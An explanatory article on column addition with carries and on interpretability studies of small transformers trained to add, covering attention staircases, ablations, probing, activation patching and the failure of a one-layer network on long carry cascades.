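# Column addition with carries as an explanation of small transformers trained to add

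## Column addition and the small transformers trained on it

Column addition is the method for adding whole numbers that most people learn at school. A pupil writes one number under the other, lining up units with units and tens with tens. The pupil then adds each column, starting from the right, and carries a one to the next column whenever the total is ten or more.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Large transformers pick up some arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. A few researchers have instead trained very small ones, often with one to three layers, only on sums, and then examined the trained networks to find out how they add. The usual first guess is that they use the column method taught in school. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) takes the human strategy as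 its model and asserts that a transformer breaks addition into the same subtasks. Whether that guess is a good one depends on details of the method that a pupil can safely ignore.

### The carry rule

Count the columns from the right, with the units as column 0. Let a_i and b_i be the two digits in column i, let s_i be the answer digit there, and let c_i be the incoming carry, the carry that arrives in column i from the right. Nothing arrives in the units column, so c_0 = 0. The whole method is two lines, worked for column 0, then column 1, and so on leftwards:

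s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

Here "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit, so 13 mod 10 is 3. A column never carries more than 1, because its largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If the leftmost column produces a carry, that carry becomes an extra digit at the front of the answer.

The sum 555 + 448 goes like this:

| Column | Digits | Sum of the digits alone | Incoming carry | Total | Answer digit | Carry passed on |
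|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5, 8 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 5, 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 5, 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (thousands) | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1003, and all three columns carry a one. The units column carries because 5 and 8 make 13. The tens digits, 5 and 4, make 9, and a column that makes 9 carries only if it receives a carry. The hundreds digits also make 9, so the 1 at the front of 1003 comes from a carry that began in the units and passed through the tens and hundreds. A carry that passes through one or more columns that make 9 is called a cascade.

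Two quantities depend only on a column's own two digits. The column digit is (a_i + b_i) mod 10, which leaves out any incoming carry. The own carry is 1 if the two digits alone sum to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The incoming carry, however, may depend on every column further right. The names vary from paper to paper. For instance, Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, call the column digit "Base Add" and the own carry "Make Carry 1".

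### How far carries travel in random sums

There are 100 pairs of digits. One pair sums to 0, two sum to 1, and so on up to nine that sum to 8, so 45 pairs sum to 8 or less. Ten pairs sum to 9. The other 45 sum to 10 or more, from nine pairs at 10 down to one at 18. A column of random digits therefore always carries in 45 percent of cases and never carries in another 45 percent, whatever is in the columns to its right. In the remaining 10 percent, where the digits sum to 9, the carry depends on those columns. This status (certain carry, certain no carry, or undecided) is the column's three-valued carry.

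For a carry to start in one column and pass through the next k columns, the starting column has to sum to 10 or more and each of the next k columns has to sum to exactly 9. Random digits in different columns are independent, so the probability of this is 0.45 × 0.1^k. For k = 2, as in 555 + 448, that is 0.45 percent. For a carry that runs from the units column to the front of a five-digit sum, k is 4 and the probability is about one in 22,000.

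*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports cascades of length 4 in roughly 8.3 out of 10,000 random five-digit sums. This agrees with the formula if the length includes the column where the carry starts. Such a cascade can then start in the units column and stop before the leading column, or start in the tens column, and the formula gives a combined frequency of 8.55 out of 10,000.

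In a column well to the left, the chance of an incoming carry is the sum of the chances for each possible starting column, 0.45 + 0.045 + 0.0045 and so on, which approaches one half. Nine in ten of these carries come from the column immediately to the right. A network could therefore use only the carry that this neighbouring column's two digits produce by themselves, and ignore everything further right. It would err only when those digits sum to 9 and the neighbour itself receives a carry, which happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of cases. Including one more column would reduce the error rate to half a percent. Training on random sums therefore offers very little reward for handling long cascades, and a high average score on random sums is weak evidence that a network can handle them.

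### What happens to a sum inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, the pieces its designers divide text into. In these experiments a token is normally a single character, so the completed sum 54321+77779=132100, one of Quirke and Barez's examples, has 18 tokens and occupies 18 positions. At each position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that begins as a code for the token there. Each layer then adds its results to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel, which every layer reads from and writes to but which does no processing itself.

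A transformer processes its input with attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads move information from one position to another. For example, a head operating at the "=" sign can copy information from the positions of the two hundreds digits and add it to the vector at "=". The weights that determine how much it copies from each position form its attention pattern, which researchers can plot and inspect. MLP layers work at each position separately, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, and perform much of the nonlinear computation, such as turning "a 5 and an 8" into "a 3". Because only attention heads move information between positions, the network needs them to bring together the two digits of a column and any information it uses from the columns further right.

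After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token. The top-scoring token is appended to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next. In models that generate text this way, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the units digit just before the "=" sign and the "=" sign itself are the first positions where all the digits are available. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, instead mostly studied encoder models, in which every position can draw on every other. Kruthoff put three "=" signs after each three-digit sum and read all three answer digits off those positions at once.

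The school method is hard to apply when a network generates its answer one token at a time. In plain order, with the highest digit first, the network has to produce the front digit straight after the "=" sign. A pupil works out that digit last, because it can depend on a carry that starts in the units column. For example, 555 + 445 is 1000, while 555 + 444 is 999, which these networks usually write at a fixed length as 0999. Lowering one units digit by one changes every digit of the answer, including the front one. The front digit depends on the units column in this way whenever each column in between sums to 9.

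Quirke and Barez conclude that a model which writes from left to right "can't use the human process". This is plainly true of the order in which the model writes digits, but less clearly true of what the network computes before writing the first one. The layers run in sequence, so in principle they could work out carries from the right before the model writes anything. But a two-layer network has few steps in which to pass a carry through ten columns one at a time, so if it gets such sums right while writing from left to right, it probably processes several columns together. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by training on reversed digits, with the units digit first.

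### Four ways of looking inside

In ablation, the least precise method, the researcher overwrites one component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, then checks which sums go wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head only delivers carries, removing it should make the model get 27 + 35 wrong but have little effect on a carry-free sum such as 21 + 34. However, a component may hold several kinds of information, and ablation destroys all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the ablated head was unused.

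Probing tests whether a quantity is present in the residual stream. The researcher trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict something like the incoming carry from the vector at some position. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple network, built for the purpose, in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. The counts above also show that the neighbouring column's own carry agrees with the incoming carry in about 95 percent of random cases, so a probe that predicts the incoming carry with 95 percent accuracy may have found only the neighbour's own carry. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to test on sums in which the neighbouring column's digits add up to 9.

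Principal component plots show the same vectors visually. The vectors have too many dimensions to plot directly (128 in Kruthoff's networks), so the method finds the directions along which a large collection of them varies most and plots each vector along the first two. Each dot is one sum, coloured by some property of the sum, such as whether a given column needs a carried one. Separate clusters of colour suggest that the network represents the property at that point. Kruthoff made such plots from 20,000 random sums. In some cases one of the two main directions was unrelated to carrying and the carry appeared along a weaker direction, so a plot without clusters does not rule out that the network represents the carry. Clusters, like a probe's success, show only a correlation between the vectors and the property.

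Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is a more exact test. In Heimersheim and Nanda's description, the researcher runs the network on one input and saves the value of one internal component. The researcher then runs the network on a similar input, replaces that component's value with the saved one, and examines the output.

In 27 + 35 = 62, the units add to 12, which sends a one into the tens, where 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The sum 21 + 34 = 55 has the same tens digits but no carry, because 1 + 4 is only 5. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head holds the carry into the tens. She saves the head's output during 21 + 34 and substitutes it for the head's output during 27 + 35. If she is right, the tens digit would become 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, the units digit would stay at 2, and the network would answer 52. The experiment is useful because damage to the network could produce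 many wrong answers, but the hypothesis predicts 52 specifically, which is wrong for both sums. If the answer stays at 62, either the head does not hold the carry or some other component holds it too. If the answer becomes 55, the patch has also transferred the units digit from 21 + 34.

An answer of 52 would not be enough to show that the head holds the carry. The tens digit of 55 is also 5, so a head that held the finished tens digit, with the carry already added, would produce 52 too. Taking the saved value from 61 + 12 = 73 would distinguish the two possibilities. This sum has no carry into the tens either, so the carry hypothesis still predicts 52, but a head that held the finished digit would now give 72. A useful control is 28 + 36 = 64, which does carry a one into the tens. If the head holds only the carry, copying its output from that sum should change nothing.

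A researcher can patch in either direction, removing the carry from 27 + 35 or adding one to 21 + 34, in which case the hypothesis predicts 65. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different results. If two heads both deliver the carry and either is enough, removing it from one head has no effect, but adding it through one head works. If the network needs both heads, removing the carry from one head has an effect, but adding it through one head does not. A researcher who patches in only one direction can easily miss part of the mechanism.

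### A right answer by another route

These tools are needed because correct answers don't show how a network adds. A network that adds perfectly may never compute an own carry or an incoming carry, and if it does, it may not work from right to left. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then the third. If the network does the same, patching the sum of the first two numbers from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3 should make it output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a network that added the last two numbers first would be equally correct on every ordinary input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) lists alternative methods, which add different pairs first or all three numbers at once, and tests them by patching a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on the task.

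For sums of several digits, more explanations compete with column addition. A network could combine the three-valued carries of many columns at once, which hardware designers call carry lookahead. It could also use a method unlike column addition. In modular addition, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock, networks tend to learn Fourier features, which represent numbers using waves and involve no carries. *Assign and Add* (2026) relies on this finding from earlier work. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a collection of rules of thumb in general language models, with no part dedicated to carries.

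The two questions about a trained adder are therefore whether it computes and uses the quantities of column addition, and whether it does so in the order taught in school. In the circuit studies of 2024 to 2026, the answers differ from one quantity to the next.

### Why researchers chose addition

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give the main reason for studying addition. Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most of what neural networks do, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed mechanism is real or a plausible artefact. With addition, anyone can compute the right output for any input, and at least one exact method is known in advance, along with the cases that are hard for it. Memorisation is also easy to rule out, because there are 10 billion different five-digit questions and Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million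 of them.

Sums also fall into natural groups. Kruthoff divides three-digit sums into five groups, according to which columns make a carry and whether that carry meets a 9. He can then check which groups fail when a component is missing.

Researchers can also specify the hard cases exactly and generate as many as they like. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) tests networks on sums with the longest possible chain of carries for their length, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a test set with at least 500 examples for each chain length, since random sampling would hardly ever produce long chains.

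*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) counts a sum of two numbers as a hard-carry case when every column carries a one, but these cases are not equally hard. In its example, 999 + 999 = 1998, every column produces a carry on its own, so a network that looks just one column to the right will get the sum right. In 381 + 619, only the units column produces a carry on its own, and the other columns carry only because they receive a one. The same network would answer 900 instead of 1000.

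## Adding a column and making a single carry

A pupil adding 7 and 5 writes a 2 and carries a one. Kruthoff splits this procedure into four steps: add the two digits of each column, determine whether the total reaches ten, determine which columns need a carried one, and add the one there. The second step gives a column's own carry, and the third gives its incoming carry. A column's incoming carry differs from the own carry of the column to its right only in a cascade.

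Kruthoff claims that in small two-layer networks, the first layer adds each column and determines whether the sum reaches ten, the second layer's attention heads determine where a carried one must go, and the final MLP layer adds it.

### Five classes of three-digit sum

Kruthoff used all pairs of numbers with a sum below 1000. There are 500,500 such pairs if zero is included and 12 + 34 counts separately from 34 + 12. He trained the networks on 30 percent of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

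Each layer had two attention heads. For an input such as 251+162===, the model outputs the hundreds digit at the first "=" sign, the tens digit at the second and the units digit at the third. Kruthoff trained six copies from different random starting weights, and all six two-layer copies reached perfect accuracy.

The limit of 1000 keeps the problem small. The hundreds column never carries, and no carry arrives in the units, so only the tens digit and the hundreds digit can need a carried one. That leaves five classes of sum:

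| Class | Example | Digits that need a carried one | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 345 = 468 | none | 33.2% |
| Only the tens reach ten | 251 + 162 = 413 | hundreds | 22.3% |
| Only the units reach ten, and the tens sum to 8 or less | 127 + 235 = 362 | tens | 22.3% |
| Units and tens both reach ten | 157 + 265 = 422 | tens, hundreds | 18.2% |
| Units reach ten, tens sum to 9 (cascade) | 147 + 255 = 402 | tens, hundreds | 4.0% |

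The shares come from counting digit pairs. For the cascade class, 45 pairs of units digits sum to 10 or more, 10 pairs of tens digits sum to 9, and 45 pairs of hundreds digits sum to 8 or less, so adding the carried one doesn't cause another carry. The class therefore contains 45 × 10 × 45 = 20,250 sums.

### How attention adds two digits

In the first layer, the position of each digit attends to the digit in the same column of the other number. In 251 + 162, the positions of the 5 and the 6 attend to each other. In a grid of attention weights, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it attends to, the large weights form diagonal steps, which Kruthoff calls a staircase.

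The head only copies, and the skip connection adds the head's output to the vector already at the position. Once the head has copied a version of the code for 6 to the position of the 5, that position holds a weighted sum of the two codes. When Kruthoff removed the information in the skip connection, average accuracy fell to 0.13. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the addition, because it also removes each position's own digit.

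Adding the codes of two digits does not by itself add the digits. The code for 2 plus the code for 1 is generally a different vector from the code for 3 plus the code for 0, although both pairs sum to 3. Kruthoff therefore calls this addition "naive". There are 100 pairs of digits and only 19 possible sums, so the rest of the network has to group the pairs that have the same sum.

In his principal component plots, the main direction after the first attention layer already separates columns that sum to ten or more from columns that do not. After the first MLP layer the groups are tighter, and in the tens and units a second direction separates the columns that sum to exactly 9. So by the end of the first layer, the model seems to represent something like the three-valued carry.

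The reason the 9s stand apart is less clear. Kruthoff's explanation is that a 9 can only come from a column that doesn't produce a carry itself. If the network singled out the 9s because their carry is undecided, it would not need to do so in the units, where no carry arrives. But an MLP layer applies the same weights at every position, so a distinction that is useful in the tens could easily appear in the units too.

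### Networks with one layer

Two-layer networks form the staircase early in training. In one-layer networks, Kruthoff saw it form later, when the attention pattern for the tens and units columns changed suddenly, sometimes at different times in the two heads. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) dropped at the same time.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a more gradual process behind a similar drop. Their main task was to add neighbouring numbers in a list, with totals that wrap around at 17. They measured how much of a one-layer network's attention fell on the right positions, and this share rose steadily while the loss was still almost flat. The disagreement with Kruthoff may be partly due to scale. The rise in attention took place between about steps 50 and 150, whereas Kruthoff plots his results by complete passes through the training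 sums, each of which takes about 147 steps.

Gopalani and Hu also tested whether attention was slowing the network's learning. When they fixed the attention and embedding weights at their final values and trained only the remaining parts from scratch, the long flat stretch disappeared. Starting with the finished MLP weights did not have this effect, so for their task the attention pattern was the slow part to learn.

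Kruthoff's one-layer networks never added perfectly, even with the staircase in place. In the plots, their sums were grouped by whether a column reached ten, but never by whether it needed a carried one. He concludes that these networks do not implement carrying. He also compares his two-layer networks with a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry, and notes that both need one interaction between positions to combine a column's digits and another to bring in the carry.

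A single layer can instead divide the work among heads that operate in parallel. *Position Coupling* (2024) examines a one-layer network with two heads, trained on sums of up to five digits, whose inputs mark which digits share a column. One head attends to the two digits needed for the sum without the carry, and the other attends to three positions that determine the carry. Quirke and Barez's one-layer networks, which generate their answers digit by digit, also split these jobs between heads. Kruthoff's one-layer networks therefore failed more because of his set-up than because of a limit on what one layer can do.

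### Determining where a one must go

After the first layer, the positions of the 5 and the 6 in 251 + 162 hold information about the whole tens column. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on this information, so the second layer has to move it. In the network that Kruthoff examines most closely, one second-layer head reads from the tens positions and writes to the first "=" sign, where the network outputs the hundreds digit. The other head and the skip connection supply the sum of the hundreds column. In a sum such as 127 + 235, the second "=" sign receives information from the units. In his other networks, Kruthoff found that this was typically not the only path for the information.

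In every network, one of the two heads mattered more, and he calls it the decision head. He removed it by setting its output to zero, and in a separate experiment he did the same to the final MLP layer. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the proportion of digits that were correct and the second is the proportion that were off by exactly one. Both are averaged over the six networks.

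| Class | Without decision head: hundreds | Without decision head: tens | Without final MLP: hundreds | Without final MLP: tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Only the tens reach ten | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Only the units reach ten | 0.58 / 0.42 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| Both reach ten | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.14 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.99 |
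| Cascade | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

Without the decision head, the networks often add a carried one where none belongs. In sums with no carry, the hundreds digit is right about half the time (0.52) and one too high the rest (0.48), and the tens digit is too high more often than it is right. The units digit is always correct, as are digits that need a carried one.

The even split at the hundreds digit is an average over networks that behaved very differently. Kruthoff gives the variation between them as about 0.38, which is large for a proportion near one half, so some networks must have been right most of the time and others wrong most of the time. The perfect scores on digits that need a one don't show that a network has information about the carry, because a network that adds ones too freely will get those digits right either way. Kruthoff also replaced the head's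 output with zero, not with its average, so the tendency to add ones may partly reflect how the final MLP layer responds to a zero. The experiment does show that the network needs information from the head to leave a one out.

In the plots, the main direction after the second attention layer separates digits that need a carried one from digits that don't. The two groups overlapped when Kruthoff removed the decision head but stayed apart when he removed the other head. At the hundreds digit, the cascade sums fall on the same side as the other sums that need a one. A network that tracked only the carries each column produces by itself would have put them with the no-carry sums, because their tens column doesn't produce one. The networks' accuracy is further evidence that they handle cascades, since a network that ignored them would have got 4 percent of all sums wrong. These networks therefore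 compute the incoming carry, at least across the one column that a cascade can cross here.

### Adding the carried one

Removing the final MLP layer produces almost the opposite errors. In sums without a carry, 0.90 to 0.96 of the digits are still correct. Where a digit needs a carried 1, it is one too low in 0.86 to 1.0 of cases. For 127 + 235, the damaged network would typically answer 352 instead of 362. For the cascade 147 + 255, it would answer 392 instead of 402. The digits 3, 9 and 2 are what the three columns give without any carries.

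The study's clearest match with the school method is probably that the network keeps the column digit and the incoming carry separate until its final step. Without its last component, the network outputs the column digits, (a_i + b_i) mod 10, nearly everywhere. In 157 + 265, for example, the tens digits sum to 11, and the damaged network outputs 1 in that column because it has dropped the ten but not added the carry from the units.

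As a second test, Kruthoff compared the vectors for sums with the same answer digit before and after the final MLP layer. A tens digit of 6 can come from 2 + 4, or from 2 + 3 and a carried one. If the layer adds the one, it should move the vectors for these two cases closer together. The spread in their similarity did shrink, to 0.42 of its earlier size at the hundreds digit and 0.13 at the tens digit. But it also shrank to 0.28 at the units digit, where there is never a one to add, so some of the shrinking has a cause other than carrying, perhaps preparing the output.

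Only some of the layer's neurons are needed for the carry. Kruthoff selected those that were more active on sums with a carry than without, which were about 86 of the 128 neurons in the network he studied most closely. With these switched off, the network got every digit that needed a carried one wrong by exactly one, and every other digit right. Removing the whole layer gave a less clean result. These "carry neurons" make up two thirds of the layer, so they are not a small specialised group. In a network with 1024 neurons in the layer, the same method selected about 650, a similar proportion.

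One plot shows the vectors just before the carried one is added. At the tens digit of one network, they formed a pentagon. Each corner held two digits that are five apart (0 and 5, 1 and 6, and so on), and the corners followed in order around the pentagon. A third direction separated digits below 5 from the rest. Sums that needed a carried one formed the same pentagon, but with the answer digits shifted by one corner. This shift would be expected if the pentagon still represented the column digit and the final MLP layer had yet to add the one. Even where a network follows the steps of column addition, it may therefore perform them in a form that few pupils would recognize.

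### Other sizes and designs

Kruthoff found much the same division of labour in other two-layer networks when he changed the amount of training data, the size of the MLP layers or the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. The details varied, however. One of the networks trained on only 10 percent of the sums already passed information between neighbouring columns in the first layer, and its second attention layer no longer determined where a carried one should go.

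In three-layer networks, the first layer again separated columns that reach ten from those that do not, and the final MLP layer again added most of the carried ones. Without that final layer, digits that needed a carried one were one too low in roughly 0.8 of cases, except for the tens digit in cascade sums, which stayed correct in 0.99 of cases. Some earlier part of these networks must therefore turn a 9 into a 0 when a carry arrives, so the network, unlike the pupil, does not add the one in a single step. Kruthoff also found no single decision head. Removing any one head in the last two layers made no significant difference to accuracy, and he suspects that the decision is spread across heads in both layers.

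He also trained decoders, which generate the answer one digit at a time. The staircase appears in a modified form. The first layer moves information from the digits of the first number to those of the second, because no position can read from later ones. One second-layer head brings in information from the column to the right, and without it answers were again either correct or off by one. The other handles the current column, and without it accuracy on sums with a carry fell to 34%. When the final MLP layer was removed, digits that needed a carried 1 were too low in 70% to 100% of cases. About 92 neurons were responsible for adding the carried 1, close to the number in the encoder, but the groups in the plots were less distinct. Kruthoff also reports suggestive signs of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

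### How closely the networks follow the school method

Kruthoff's networks compute the same quantities as column addition, but it is less clear whether they compute them in the same order. To add 147 and 255, a pupil carries a one to the tens, writes a 0 there, and only then carries a one to the hundreds. The encoder networks produce all three digits in parallel. If each step happens exactly where Kruthoff places it, the second attention layer supplies the carries to the tens and the hundreds at the same time, so the network can't finish the tens before it computes the carry to the hundreds. It would have to combine the facts that the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits sum to at least ten in one operation, which is carry lookahead on a very small scale.

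A network could also follow the pupil's method more closely. The first attention layer could bring the units digits and the tens digits to the tens column, and the first MLP layer could then determine whether the tens carry. The second layer would only have to pass the result to the hundreds column. The network that passed information between columns early may have done something like this. Both schemes give the right answer to all 500,500 sums, because a cascade of carries can pass through only the tens column. The ablations and plots do not distinguish between the two schemes.

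Kruthoff trained one network on four-digit addition, where carries can cascade further. It had two layers and reached perfect accuracy on about 50 million sums, of which 0.4 percent contain a carry that starts in the units and passes through both the tens and the hundreds. That carry moves between columns three times, but two attention layers allow only two exchanges between positions, so the network must handle more than one column at once at some point. Kruthoff does not trace how it does this, but he notes that the sums that need a carried one are less cleanly separated from the others at the thousands digit, where these cascades end.

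Activation patching would be a more direct test, but Kruthoff relies on ablations and plots. Quirke and colleagues later patched their own networks, and switching only the deciding carry changed exactly the expected digit. Kruthoff says in a footnote that he uses the word "algorithm" loosely, because his networks do not work on longer numbers without some extra training on them.

### A network trained to use few connections

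Ordinary training rewards correct answers and does nothing to keep the mechanism simple. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for complexity. In standard attention, every permitted connection between two positions has a nonzero weight, so some information can flow along all of them. Draye and colleagues put a gate on each connection, which is either open or closed, and penalise the network for the expected number of open gates.

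Most of their work concerns language models, but they introduce the idea with two-digit addition. They trained two networks with four layers and one head per layer, one with standard attention and the other with gates. Both added correctly. In the standard network, attention was spread so widely that the examples show no recognisable method. In the gated network, each answer digit read from the matching input digits in the first layer. In the second layer, it read the carry, but only in sums that needed one. The examples include one sum that carries once and another that carries twice.

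These two layers look like a column step followed by a carry step, in the same order as in Kruthoff's networks. The evidence is thinner than Kruthoff's because it consists of attention patterns for a few sums, and Draye and colleagues report no ablation or patching for this experiment. Attention patterns show which positions the network attends to, but not what information it takes from them or how it uses that information. The label "carry" is therefore a natural interpretation, not a tested result.

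The comparison also does not show how the standard network adds. It may compute the same column digits and carries in a scattered form, or it may use another method. The gated network is weak evidence about this, because the penalty can change the mechanism as well as expose it. Draye and colleagues compared gated and ordinary versions of the language model GPT-2 on two language tasks and found that 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same. On ordinary text, only 5 to 10 percent of individual connections matched, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. They conclude that the penalty reorganises the computation instead of only trimming it. A readable pattern does not always require a penalty, however, since Kruthoff's staircases appeared in networks with standard attention.

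## Carries that pass through several columns

In Kruthoff's three-digit sums, a carry can pass through only one column that makes 9, but in five-digit sums it can pass through four. Quirke and Barez examined how a one-layer network with three attention heads handles such sums when it writes its answers in plain order. They found that it is reliable when a carry passes through one 9 but not when a carry passes through two or more in a row. They explain that, for most digits, the network uses information from no further than two columns to the right. A pupil doesn't have this limit, because the carry from the previous column already reflects every column further right.

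### Five sub-tasks

Quirke and Barez start by dividing addition into small tasks. Three use only the two digits in a single column, and two combine neighbouring columns.

| Sub-task | Columns needed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | i | Gives the column digit |
| Make Carry 1 | i | Gives the own carry |
| Make Sum 9 | i | Gives 1 if a_i + b_i is exactly 9 |
| Use Carry 1 | i, i−1 | Adds the own carry of column i−1 to column i |
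| Use Sum 9 | i, i−1, i−2 | Adds a one to column i if column i−1 sums to 9 and column i−2 has an own carry |

The paper's definition of Make Sum 9 misprints the digit sum as 0. Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9 together give the column's three-valued carry.

Use Sum 9 covers a carry that passes through one column whose digits sum to 9. Quirke and Barez point out that for a longer cascade, such as the one in 445 + 555, the network would have to apply Use Sum 9 repeatedly, from right to left.

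### Three heads, one column apart

The network computes the leading digit, s_5, at the "=" sign, then s_4 at the position of s_5, and so on down to the units digit.

For the thousands digit, s_3, the first head attends to the two tens digits, the second to the two hundreds digits and the third to the two thousands digits. In Quirke and Barez's account, the first head supplies the own carry of the tens, the second supplies the own carry of the hundreds and whether the two hundreds digits sum to 9, and the third supplies the column digit of the thousands. The MLP layer then combines the three results into s_3.

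At the next position, each head attends one column further to the right. The first now attends to the units, the second to the tens and the third to the hundreds, and the network computes s_2. The attention plot shows this shift as two parallel staircases, one through the digits of each number, with steps three positions wide.

The heads therefore attend to the tens column three times, whereas a pupil would deal with it once. The network first has to determine whether the tens carry into the hundreds and might affect the thousands, then whether the tens carry or sum to 9, and finally what their column digit is. The last two answer digits need less work, because the tens have only one column to their right and the units have none.

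This arrangement is tidy partly because Quirke and Barez chose a network with three heads, whose attention patterns were the easiest to interpret. Networks with two or four heads also learned the task. With two heads, a single head attended to more than one pair of digits. With four, two of the heads followed the same staircase, and removing either one raised the loss, so they seem to have performed one function together. But the three-wide staircase also appears in networks trained on 10-digit and 15-digit sums.

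### A sum that works and a sum that fails

Quirke and Barez also give the method as pseudocode. In the notation used here, the network replaces the incoming carry c_i with an estimate, g_i:

g_i = 1 if a_(i−1) + b_(i−1) is 10 or more

g_i = 1 if a_(i−1) + b_(i−1) is exactly 9 and a_(i−2) + b_(i−2) is 10 or more

g_i = 0 otherwise

s_i = (a_i + b_i + g_i) mod 10

The printed pseudocode needs two small corrections. One condition uses "greater than 0" instead of "at least 0", so the tens column would never receive a carry from the units. The loop also stops before the extra digit at the front, unless both numbers begin with a zero.

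With these repairs, the method gets 17811 + 22222 = 40033 right:

| Column | Sum of its digits | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | Estimated carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none | none | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | none | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The important row is column 4. The column to its right sums to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one. The next column to the right sums to 10, so it carries 1, which raises the 9 to 10 and produces a carry into column 4.

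In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry has to pass through two 9s:

| Column | Sum of its digits | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | Estimated carry | True incoming carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

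At column 3, the two columns that the method checks both sum to 9. The units column sums to 10 and starts a carry that should reach column 3, but the units are one column beyond those the method checks. The method therefore adds no carry, and the answer comes out as 000000.

Quirke and Barez's test questions include 81818 + 18182 = 100000, where the carry passes through four 9s. The method gives 099000 for this sum. The first three digits are wrong, and the last three are correct because the column where the carry starts is within their reach.

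Quirke and Barez say that they predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. The network had a high loss on cascades like 445 + 555. They do not list its wrong answers. Such a list would have been a sharper test, because the method predicts particular wrong answers, such as 000000 and 099000, whereas a network that failed on long cascades for some other reason could make many different mistakes.

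### What the ablations add

Quirke and Barez overwrote the network's vector at one position at a time. At the first eleven positions, where the network has not yet received the whole question, the loss stayed at 0.070. At the next six, from the "=" sign to the tens digit of the answer, the loss rose to between 0.32 and 1.18. They conclude that the network does the whole calculation in six steps. When they disabled all three heads at one of these positions, the network usually got only one digit wrong, the one it was about to write.

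A one-layer network has to start late, though they present the late start as something it learned to do when it could have begun earlier. Its attention heads read the vectors as they are before the layer has done any work, so a result computed at one position can't reach a later position. The network passes forward only the digit it writes. The six steps are therefore a consequence of the design, and the ablation could hardly have come out differently.

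The network can't keep a running carry, as the school method does, because it writes the answer from left to right. The digits it has already written can't pass a carry to the next one, so it has to work out each digit afresh from the question.

The ablations of single heads are more informative, because the design doesn't determine which head does which job. On sums without carries, removing the third head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. Giving all ten digits equal probability would produce a loss of about 2.3, so the network did worse without its third head than it would have by guessing uniformly, as one would expect if it still made confident predictions but had lost the column digit.

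An appendix table numbers the heads differently and gives different figures for the same kind of test: 4.712 for the most important head, and 0.016 and 0.062 for the other two. Quirke and Barez do not explain the discrepancy, but both sets of figures show equally clearly that one head is essential and the other two are minor.

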